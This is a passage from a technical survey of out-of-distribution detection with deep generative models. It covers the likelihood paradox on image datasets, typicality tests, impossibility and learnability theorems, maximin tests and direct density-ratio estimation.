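The same thing happened with a model trained on small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), which averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits (MNIST). An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, which computes only a lower bound on the likelihood, also showed the effect. Averaging five separately trained flows or stopping training early made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

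The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, even though it assigned high density to images of them. A region can have high density and low probability if its volume is small enough, and in 3,072 dimensions it does not have to be much narrower in each direction for that to happen. A region 2.1 times narrower in every direction has about $2^{3300}$ times less volume.

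### Typical sets or estimation error?

If house numbers have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, then rejecting low-density inputs is the wrong rule, and even a perfect model of that distribution would fail to detect them. Otherwise, the model has learned the wrong density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) criticised the rule in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their main illustration is a normal distribution in many dimensions. With 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, the density is highest at the centre, about $10^{667}$ times the density at an ordinary sample. But about 96% of samples lie between 54 and 57 units from the centre, because there is much more volume at that distance. These samples also have nearly the same log density. The typical set consists of the inputs whose log density is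 close to the average, and it can contain nearly all the probability while excluding the point of highest density.

This suggests a test that rejects likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Its score is

$$s(x) = \big|-\log p_\theta(x) - H\big|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues formulated the test for batches of inputs, whose log likelihoods it averages, and set the threshold by resampling held-out in-distribution data. A batch of one is the hardest case. The test can't detect OOD inputs whose likelihoods fall in the ordinary range.

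In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the detection failures to the model instead. They consider it implausible that the process behind CIFAR-10 would produce an image of a house number, even in an infinite sample. If it never would, the true density of such images is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them.

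They also show how small an error can make OOD inputs more likely than in-distribution ones. Suppose the in-distribution inputs are a million equally likely images, and the OOD inputs are 100 others. If a model wrongly spreads slightly more than 0.01% of the total probability evenly over those 100 images, each becomes more likely than any in-distribution image. The model's average log likelihood on in-distribution images falls by only 0.0001, from −13.8155 to −13.8156. Ordinary evaluations would not detect this error, and the model would still generate in-distribution images 99.99% of the time.

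Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, all heads is the single most likely sequence, but it isn't typical. If we swap one typical sequence for all heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable, so size and probability can't be the reason to prefer the typical set. This seems right, and the density ratio explains why. Rejecting all heads makes sense if we suspect a coin that always lands heads, which is an assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$.

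Another of their arguments is weaker, because two distributions can overlap so slightly that errors practically never occur. They note that no detector can be perfect if the distributions overlap, and they find it implausible that no detector could perfectly separate animals from house numbers.

The typicality test catches many house numbers, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same test would also correct for estimation error, because a model that wrongly inflates some likelihoods will push them far from the average.

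Guth and colleagues later found that the log densities of photographs vary widely instead of clustering around an average, as they do for a normal distribution. The densities of the most and least probable images in their test set differed by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. If their estimates are right, ordinary images have a wide range of likelihoods, and the normal distribution is a poor analogy for them.

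In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that a flow trained on clothing assigned lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to handwritten digits. The flow's density is the exact density of the images it generates, so rejecting low-density inputs can fail even without estimation error. The result does not show that this also happens with the exact density of real photographs.

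Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption about the real distribution is untestable, but estimation error still seems the more likely explanation for the results on house numbers. They trained an autoregressive model to give low likelihoods to particular OOD images, and its likelihoods on in-distribution images stayed high. Evidently the training data barely constrain the density of those OOD images, which is another instance of the rare-region problem.

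### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Estimation error alone doesn't explain why the errors favour house numbers over CIFAR-10 and never the reverse. Several accounts try to explain this.

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the pixel values of the two datasets have similar averages, but SVHN's vary 11% to 21% less, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified flow that stretches volume equally everywhere, they derived an approximation in which lower variance leads to higher likelihood for any parameter values. The approximation also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, which they confirmed.

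According to Kamkari and colleagues' summary, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows built from convolutions, which process small patches of an image, rely heavily on local detail and on correlations between neighbouring pixels. The pixels of a smooth image are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the image depicts. Zhang and colleagues report that a separate group replaced the convolutions in Glow with layers that connect all pixels, and that detection improved even though the likelihoods got worse. This result is hard to explain if the detection rule is the only problem.

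Serrà and colleagues (2020) proposed correcting for image complexity. They compress each image with a general-purpose compressor such as PNG and treat the image as out-of-distribution if the model's likelihood implies many more bits than the compressed file uses. The compressor supplies a stand-in for $p_{\text{out}}$.

An identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022), which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take as their starting point, connects these accounts to the dispute about estimation error:

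$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p_\theta] = \text{KL}(p_{\text{out}}\|p_\theta) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{in}}\|p_\theta) + H(p_{\text{out}}) - H(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The left-hand side is the average log likelihood of in-distribution inputs minus that of out-of-distribution inputs, which must be positive for a detector to work. The entropy $H$ is the average negative log density, and it is low for distributions concentrated in a small volume. The divergence $\text{KL}(q\|p_\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution $q$, and it is never negative.

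If the true in-distribution density is zero on images of house numbers, a perfect model has an infinite $\text{KL}(p_{\text{out}}\|p_\theta)$ and detection succeeds. A real model gives these images some density, so the term is finite, and the low entropy of simple images can outweigh it. The same identity explains how even a perfect model can fail. With $N(0,1)$ as in-distribution and $N(0,0.1^2)$ as OOD, the divergence contributes 1.81 and the difference in entropies contributes −2.30. The total is −0.49, so the OOD inputs have higher log-density on average.

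Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise only to the house numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 (2.6 of the 256 brightness levels) raised the AUROC from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The noise hardly changed the content of the images, so the likelihood must depend mostly on fine detail.

Kamkari and colleagues describe the same imbalance geometrically. A model in three dimensions might put 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet measuring 1 × 1 × 0.0001 units and 0.1% on a thread measuring 1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001. The thread has a ten-thousandth of the sheet's volume and about a thousandth of its probability, so its density is about ten times as high, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. In their account, simple images lie on something like the thread. Their detector therefore uses the trained model to estimate the local dimension around an input,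 and accepts the input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

These accounts are largely compatible. The model can err in regions where data are rare, its architecture influences which images receive too much probability, and simple images occupy so little volume that a tiny amount of misplaced probability gives them a high density.

### Where likelihood-based detection stands

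Better generative models have not solved the problem for pixels. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and SVHN as OOD, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC for the plain likelihood of 0.063 with a flow and 0.064 with a diffusion model. Ding and colleagues saw the same reversal with a diffusion model in 2025, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer, a more recent design, can also fail badly.

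Corrections help on the well-known failure but often make results worse in other cases. Kim and Yoon compared several scores using the same type of flow. The score in the last column of the table uses a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than the flow, to measure how similar an image's features are to those of the nearest training image.

| In-distribution / OOD (AUROC) | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Feature similarity |
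|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA (faces) | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Typicality raises the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.887, but on faces it does worse than chance. Face images must tend to have likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10 images do. The complexity correction ruins a detector for handwritten digits that worked well without it.

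The geometric detector looks more consistent. With a flow, it reaches 0.936 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and matches the likelihood's 0.987 in the opposite direction, but it scores only 0.655 on faces. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues calculate them from the best results achievable over all pairs of thresholds. A developer without OOD samples would not know which pair to choose.

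Kim and Yoon also propose a method that adds more noise to an image the less its features resemble the training data, then computes the flow's likelihood. It scores 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But replacing the image entirely with the same kind of noise gives 0.994, and the similarity alone gives 0.995, so the density model contributes nothing on this pair. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat the similarity score on these datasets. In a simulation with a deliberately poor similarity score, the likelihood did raise the AUROC, from about 0.76 to about 0.8.

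Other recent work keeps the generative model but looks at more than its likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* maps an input back to the noise from which the model would generate it and tests whether that noise looks like a standard normal sample. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier corrections for reducing everything to one or a few numbers. It uses a model built from many small distributions and compares the likelihoods at all of them, but it tests batches of inputs, not single ones. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) still uses typicality, which it applies to single images, and reports large gains over earlier models.

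Likelihood works best on features from a pretrained network. Ding and colleagues tested it with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. On features from a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 92.5% for the distance to the nearest training features. On features from three convolutional networks, which have 2,048 or more dimensions instead of 768, the likelihood averaged 82% to 83% and did worse than the distance score on all three. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions make the density harder to estimate. The features must also suit the task. In microscope images of tissue, where tumours were the OOD inputs, the likelihood had an AUROC of 89% with an encoder trained on such images and 61% with one trained on everyday photographs.

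Even on features, it is unclear whether a more accurate density makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their density model and found that the better it fitted in-distribution features, the better it detected OOD inputs. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that, with normal distributions fitted to the features of a convolutional network, detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

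Both results are possible because the ideal score is the density ratio. Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong model whose density is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ detects OOD inputs better than the true $p_{\text{in}}$ does. They also produced a real case by treating one trained flow as the true distribution and briefly training a second flow on its samples. The second flow fitted those samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated them from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first flow's exact density.

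## Why the out-of-distribution density cannot be known in advance

Even an exact model of $p_{\text{in}}$ gives only the denominator of the density ratio. The numerator is $p_{\text{out}}$, and a developer's options for handling it depend on why it is unknown.

In the simplest case, $p_{\text{out}}$ is a fixed distribution that nobody has sampled yet. A new skin clinic might receive a stable mix of rare diseases, and its staff could learn the mix by recording cases for a year. In other applications, the developer knows the family of distributions but not which member will occur. A faulty sensor might read too high or too low, so that OOD readings follow $N(\mu,1)$ with unknown $\mu$.

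The hardest case is a detector that must reject "everything else". That phrase covers every distribution other than $p_{\text{in}}$, so there is no specific one to sample from. It includes a source that draws 99% of its inputs from $p_{\text{in}}$ and 1% from chest radiographs. The total variation distance between that source and $p_{\text{in}}$ is at most 0.01, so a detector's catch rate on the source can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most one percentage point.

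### A blind spot for every detector

Suppose a detector accepts every input in some region $A$. If $p_{\text{out}}$ puts all its mass in $A$, the detector accepts every OOD input and its miss rate is 100%. The same argument applies to any fixed detector that accepts some inputs.

OOD inputs may be easy to catch if their location is known. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD inputs are uniform between 0.50 and 0.51. A detector that rejects everything beyond ±1.96 misses all the OOD inputs, while one that rejects only the interval from 0.50 to 0.51 catches them all with a false-alarm rate of 0.35%. But the developer has to choose which regions to reject before knowing where the OOD inputs will be. If we divide the line into 100 intervals, each containing 1% of in-distribution inputs, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can reject five of them. If the OOD inputs all come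 from one interval picked at random, the detector has a 5% chance of catching them, which is no better than rejecting 5% of inputs at random.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score, there is an OOD distribution that differs from $p_{\text{in}}$ but produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The share of OOD inputs caught then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

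Many inputs usually share a score. The construction splits the inputs with a given score into two groups, both with positive probability, then makes one group rarer and the other more common while keeping their total probability the same. It repeats this for a range of scores. The in-distribution density factors as $p_{\text{in}}(x) = p(s)\,p(x\mid s)$, where $s$ is the score of $x$, and the construction changes only $p(x\mid s)$.

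In one of their examples, in-distribution inputs are points in the plane that follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is the negative log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. If every point moves onto the diagonal but stays the same distance from the centre, a scatter plot would show the difference immediately, but the density score can't detect it. The typicality test fails too, because it also uses only the density.

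The construction fails if no two inputs share a score, as when the input is a single number used as its own score. Such a score can still perform badly, since ranking by $x$ has an AUROC of 0.017 against $N(-3,1)$. A photograph's score is one number computed from hundreds of thousands, so many photographs will share it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a version with two OOD distributions, which the score can't distinguish from $p_{\text{in}}$ or from each other.

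The undetectable distribution in the theorem depends on the score, so a different score may detect it. For example, checking the difference between the two coordinates would reveal the points on the diagonal. But combining this check with the density score produces a new score, which generally has an undetectable distribution of its own. Without assumptions about $p_{\text{out}}$, then, no method can guarantee a result better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only after specifying which OOD distributions matter.

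### No single test is best

Even when contrived distributions are excluded, no single test is best. The table shows the share of OOD inputs that each of five detectors catches when $p_{\text{in}}$ is $N(0,1)$ and each detector's false-alarm rate is 5%.

| What the detector rejects | $N(3,1)$ | $N(-3,1)$ | $N(1,1)$ | $N(0,0.1^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | 91% | 0.0002% | 26% | 0% |
| Below −1.645 | 0.0002% | 91% | 0.4% | 0% |
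| Beyond ±1.96 | 85% | 85% | 17% | 0% |
| Within 0.063 of zero | 0.06% | 0.06% | 3% | 47% |
| A random 5% of inputs | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate against any distribution in a family. Neyman and Pearson's one-sided test has this property for means above 0, but no test has it for a family that contains both $N(3,1)$ and $N(-3,1)$, because each has a unique best test and the two tests reject opposite tails. Using the two-sided test instead of the one-sided test lowers the detection rate on $N(3,1)$ by six percentage points and raises it on $N(-3,1)$ by 85, which is worthwhile only if $N(-3,1)$ occurs often enough.

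### Weighting the candidates

One way to choose is to give each candidate distribution $p_i$ a weight $w_i$, the probability that an OOD input comes from it, and to use the mixture

$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

The mixture is a single density, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies again. Thresholding its ratio to $p_{\text{in}}$ gives the lowest average miss rate, with the candidates weighted by $w_i$. For the two candidates $N(3,1)$ and $N(-3,1)$, the best detectors with 5% false alarms are:

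| Weight on $N(-3,1)$ | Reject above | Reject below | Catches of $N(3,1)$ | Catches of $N(-3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | never | 91.2% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 1.652 | −3.18 | 91.1% | 43% |
| 10% | 1.72 | −2.45 | 90.0% | 71% |
| 50% | 1.96 | −1.96 | 85.1% | 85% |

Even a small weight on an unlikely candidate can make the test much better at detecting it. A weight of 1% raises the share caught from two in a million to 43%, while lowering the share caught from the main candidate by 0.1 percentage points. The loss is small because in-distribution inputs below −3.18 are so rare that rejecting them uses up hardly any of the allowed false alarms. The weights can also account for differences in harm. If missing an input from candidate $i$ does harm $c_i$, the developer can use weights proportional to $w_i c_i$.

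The method assumes a complete list of candidates and some basis for the weights. None of the detectors in the table catches any inputs from $N(0,0.1^2)$, which wasn't on the list. Järve and colleagues say a developer with no idea where OOD inputs will appear could assume a uniform $p_{\text{out}}$, but a uniform density is also a choice of weights.

### Preparing for the worst candidate

If nobody can defend a set of weights, the developer can look for the detector with the lowest worst-case miss rate over the family. Statisticians call this a maximin test, because it maximises the smallest share caught. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *The Minimax Principle*, show how to find one through a mixture. The least favourable weights make the mixture hardest to detect. Suppose the best test against some mixture catches a share $\beta$ of it, and at least $\beta$ of every member of the family. Any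 other test with the same false-alarm rate catches at most $\beta$ of the mixture, so the smallest share it catches over the family can't exceed $\beta$ either.

In their example, $p_{\text{in}}$ is $N(0,1)$ and the family contains every $N(\mu,1)$ with $|\mu| \ge d$, for some fixed $d > 0$. The least favourable mixture puts half its weight on each of the two nearest means, $d$ and $-d$, and the optimal test against it is the two-sided test. If $d = 3$, this test catches 85% of out-of-distribution inputs at the two nearest means and more at means further from 0, so no test with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee catching more than 85% across the family.

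The guarantee falls to 17% if means may be as close as 1 and to 8% at 0.5, and it approaches 5% as the minimum distance shrinks to zero. Lehmann and Romano call the excluded values an indifference zone, where neither decision is clearly a serious mistake. A maximin test therefore needs a boundary around the family, though it needs no weights. If the family contains every distribution, the best guarantee at a 5% false alarm rate is 5%, the same as rejecting inputs at random.

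Lehmann and Romano also treat densities that are only approximately known. Suppose a small share of each kind of input may follow any distribution. The maximin test then uses the usual density ratio but cuts it off at a lower and an upper limit. Between the limits the ranking stays the same, so small errors in the densities don't require a different kind of detector, but they do weaken the guarantee. If a tenth of OOD inputs may follow any distribution and the rest follow $N(3,1)$, the detector that rejects above 1.645 is guaranteed to catch only 82% of OOD inputs instead of 91%.

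### What in-distribution samples can teach

So far $p_{\text{in}}$ has been known exactly. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what a learner can achieve with nothing but samples from it. Their theory starts from a set of pairs $(p_{\text{in}}, p_{\text{out}})$ that might occur and a set of detectors from which the learner may choose. Leaving aside mistakes among the known classes, and counting both errors equally, the learner's error is $(1-\pi)F + \pi M$, where $F$ is its false-alarm rate and $M$ its miss rate. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given $n$ in-distribution samples, satisfies

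$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi)F+\pi M\big] - \min_h\big[(1-\pi)F_h+\pi M_h\big] \le \varepsilon(n)$$

for every pair in the set, where $h$ ranges over the available detectors and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The learner doesn't know the base rate, so its detector must come close to the best one for every value of $\pi$.

Detection is therefore learnable only if one detector can come close to the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate at the same time. Overlap between the two distributions usually makes that impossible. With $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, accepting everything gives no false alarms and rejecting everything gives no misses, but no detector has a total error below 6.7% at a base rate of one half. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the set of all pairs of distributions, unless the choice of detectors is trivial.

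Not knowing the base rate is a less serious obstacle than it sounds. Even a learner that knew both densities exactly would need the base rate to choose the best threshold, though not to find the best ranking. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that some sets with overlapping pairs are learnable when the base rate is fixed and known.

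Assuming that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap does not solve the problem either. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A flexible enough learner can then memorise its training inputs and reject the rest. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size, so the result helps little in practice.

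Other restrictions are more informative. If only finitely many in-distribution sources are possible and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single detector is nearly optimal on both kinds of error against every OOD distribution that may accompany that source. Another positive result assumes that some available detector makes no errors and that the average of the two densities lies between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in a region of finite size. The upper limit stops OOD inputs from concentrating in a tiny gap, and the lower limit means that any region without in-distribution inputs must contain OOD ones. Under these assumptions, the excess error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends the theory to the field's usual evaluation metrics and again finds both impossibility theorems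 and workable special cases.

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition to a non-uniform version, in which the algorithm may draw samples until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. They prove that non-overlap alone is still not enough. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be uniform between 0 and 1, except perhaps for a gap too short to detect from the training sample, and let every OOD input equal one value $y$ inside the gap.

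1. Suppose the learner's expected error is at most $\lambda$ for all such pairs. Accepting $y$ with probability $a$ costs $\pi a$ in misses, so $a$ is at most $\lambda/\pi$.
2. The gap could be anywhere, so this limit holds for every $y$. On average, the learner accepts at most a share $\lambda/\pi$ of the interval.
3. If there is in fact no gap, the false alarms cost at least $(1-\pi)(1-\lambda/\pi)$, which can't exceed $\lambda$.

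Rearranging gives $\lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi)$. At a base rate of 20%, the worst-case error is at least 16%, while a detector that accepts every input has an error of 20%. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that learning succeeds whenever the detectors are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and one of them is nearly optimal on both errors. Each detector in the proof accepts the whole interval except one point, so the set is very simple, and learning fails even though the set contains a perfect detector.

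The argument bears on Zhang and colleagues' view that images of animals and house numbers never overlap. If that is true, the exact $p_{\text{in}}$ is sufficient for perfect detection, but a finite sample from it is not, unless one adds a further assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri examine several:

| Assumption added to non-overlap | Learnable with no sample limit? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
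|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A known minimum distance between the two kinds of input | yes | yes, if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| One of the two densities changes gradually, at a known rate | yes | yes, if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| The in-distribution region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and $p_{\text{in}}$ has a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

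If the learner knows the minimum distance $\tau$ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, it can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training input. It never misses an out-of-distribution input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. The proof divides the in-distribution region into small cubes and requires a sample large enough to reach all the important ones. If the region is ten times as wide as $\tau$, there can be up to 800 cubes in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten, so the guarantee again suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

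Convexity allows the learner to accept everything between its training inputs. Accepting everything between them is not enough when nearly all in-distribution inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because a polygon drawn through finitely many points on the edge leaves out almost all of the rest. Requiring the in-distribution inputs to have a density rules out this case, because the edge then has probability zero.

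### Are real OOD inputs the worst case?

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that their theorems let the environment choose the worst pair for each algorithm. No such adversary is present when people evaluate detectors in practice. For example, nobody picks skin diseases because a detector will miss them. Detectors also do reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that studying the average case would give more positive results.

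This is a good reason not to read the impossibility theorems as forecasts of failure. But an average needs weights, and the average miss rate over a set of OOD distributions is exactly the miss rate on their mixture:

$$\sum_i w_i M_i = \int_A \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)\,dx,$$

where $A$ is the region that the detector accepts. Anyone who expects good average performance is therefore making a claim about $p_{\text{out}}$, namely that typical OOD inputs fall mostly where the detector rejects. Benchmark results support this claim only as far as the benchmark's OOD sets resemble those in use, and the researchers who compiled the benchmark chose those sets. The absence of an adversary also doesn't keep OOD inputs at a distance. Nobody designs a rare disease to look like eczema, but it may look like eczema anyway.

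### Changing inputs and deliberate attackers

A developer would naturally estimate the weights from past OOD inputs, which works well if $p_{\text{out}}$ is fixed. For example, if 1,000 independent OOD inputs include none of a certain kind, the developer can be 95% confident that this kind makes up less than 0.3% of OOD inputs.

That limit gives no information about next year's inputs if the source changes. Garov and Chaudhuri mention self-driving cars in new driving conditions and medical classifiers used on different patients or under different hospital protocols. Recent samples help if the developer can collect them before the source changes again.

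Attackers change their inputs because of the detector. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, model intrusion detection as a game in which the defender chooses a rejection rule within a false-alarm limit and the adversary chooses $p_{\text{out}}$. They assume that the defender knows $p_{\text{in}}$ exactly, and a substantial problem remains. The defender wants the rule that achieves

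$$\max_{\text{rule}}\ \min_{p_{\text{out}}}\ P_{\text{out}}(\text{reject}),$$

where the minimum runs over the distributions available to the adversary.

They find that a defender can gain a lot by rejecting some inputs at random. Suppose an intruder must imitate one of two kinds of legitimate user, each of which makes up 5% of the traffic, and the false-alarm limit is 5%. A fixed rule can reject only one kind, so an intruder who knows the rule imitates the other and always gets in. If the defender rejects each kind half the time, the false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the intruder fails half the time whichever kind they imitate.

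Past attacks are a poor guide to $p_{\text{out}}$ in such a game, because they reflect the rule in force at the time. Real traffic may also contain several types of attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) derives worst-case rules for attackers who respond strategically, and can include attackers with a fixed strategy by adjusting the cost of a false alarm. It does not cover attacks by adaptive algorithms. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's guarantee is similarly limited, because it applies only to a single input. An intruder who can try five times against the random rule, with a fresh draw each time, has a 97% chance of getting in at least once.

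## Estimating the ratio directly when samples of both kinds exist

A skin clinic that has recorded its unfamiliar cases for a year has samples from both $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$. It is usually better to estimate $r(x)$ directly from these samples than to estimate each density and divide. Estimating two densities means facing the curse of dimensionality twice, and a small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, base this advice on Vapnik's principle, which is to avoid density estimation because it is often harder than the task at hand.

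### Why the ratio can be simpler than the densities

Any factor that appears in both densities cancels in the ratio. For example, photographs of familiar and unfamiliar skin diseases have the same cameras, lighting and skin texture in common. A density model has to describe these shared features, whereas the ratio depends only on how the two groups differ.

In *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama tested the idea on two normal distributions that differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, 0 in one and 1 in the other. The true ratio is $e^{x_1-1/2}$ in any dimension. With 100 samples from one distribution and 1,000 from the other, the error from dividing two kernel density estimates rose sharply as the dimension grew from 1 to 20. Three methods that fit the ratio directly had much smaller errors.

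### The classifier method

The most common direct method is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the share of OOD inputs in the combined sample and $q(x)$ the classifier's probability that $x$ is OOD. The log loss is $-\log q(x)$ for an OOD input and $-\log(1-q(x))$ for an in-distribution one, so the expected loss is

$$-\int \Big[\pi_{\text{train}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\log q(x) + (1-\pi_{\text{train}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\log\big(1-q(x)\big)\Big]dx.$$

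We can minimise this separately at each $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}\;r(x).$$

The best possible $q$ is therefore the true probability that an input $x$ from the combined sample is OOD. Correcting the odds from $q$ for the training mix, as described earlier, gives $r(x)$.

In the running example, with equal numbers of samples from $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the log odds are $3x-4.5$, so the classifier has to learn only two numbers. For images we need a neural network, and its output approaches the true probability only if the network is flexible enough and is trained on enough data to prevent overfitting.

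### Fitting the ratio by least squares or Kullback–Leibler divergence

One can also fit a function $\hat r$ to the ratio without a classifier. Kanamori and colleagues minimise the squared error, averaged over in-distribution inputs:

$$\tfrac12\int \big(\hat r(x)-r(x)\big)^2 p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\hat r(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\hat r(x)] + \text{constant}.$$

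The unknown $r$ disappears from the right-hand side because $r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)$. What remains is two averages, one over each sample.

Their model of $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of up to 100 Gaussian bumps. They centre the bumps on points from the numerator's sample, since the ratio tends to be large where those points are common. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the weights $\alpha$ solve the linear equations

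$$(H+\lambda I)\,\alpha = h,$$

where $h$ contains each bump's average height over the OOD sample and $H$ contains the average product of each pair of bumps over the in-distribution sample. The method then replaces negative weights with zero. In their tests it was about as accurate as logistic regression, a simple form of the classifier method, and 5 to 10 times faster.

A Kullback–Leibler fit treats $\hat r(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ as a model of $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and minimises the divergence between them. Only one term of the divergence depends on $\hat r$, so the problem becomes

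$$\max_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log \hat r(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\hat r(x)] = 1.$$

The constraint ensures that the modelled density integrates to 1. Without it, one could improve the fit indefinitely by making $\hat r$ larger everywhere.

With unlimited data and a flexible model, all three objectives give the same $r$. With limited data, they differ in which errors they penalise most. If $\hat r$ is wrong by a given small percentage, the penalty per OOD input is proportional to $r$ for least squares, constant for Kullback–Leibler and proportional to $1/(1+r)$ for log loss with equal sample sizes. Log loss therefore penalises errors at high ratios only lightly. This could matter when OOD inputs are rare, because the threshold is then high. It is 99 if 1% of inputs are OOD and both kinds of error are equally bad.

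Least squares has the opposite problem. In the running example, the average of $r^2$ over in-distribution inputs is $e^9$, or about 8,100, and most of it comes from inputs near $x = 6$. Only one in-distribution input in a billion exceeds 6, so no realistic sample could estimate that average. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, point out that density ratios often fluctuate strongly, and estimate a relative ratio instead:

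$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha\,r(x)+1-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this never exceeds $1/\alpha$, and it rises with $r$, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

### When the distributions barely overlap

Suppose that OOD inputs follow $N(20,1)$ instead of $N(3,1)$, and that we have 1,000 samples of each kind. Nearly always, every in-distribution sample is below 4 and every OOD sample is above 16. The true log ratio is $20(x-10)$, but a classifier with log odds $5(x-10)$ also separates the samples perfectly, with a loss below $10^{-12}$ per sample. A steeper slope always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum, and the final slope depends on when training stops. At $x = 12$, a slope of 5 gives a ratio of about 22,000, while the true ratio is about $2\times10^{17}$.

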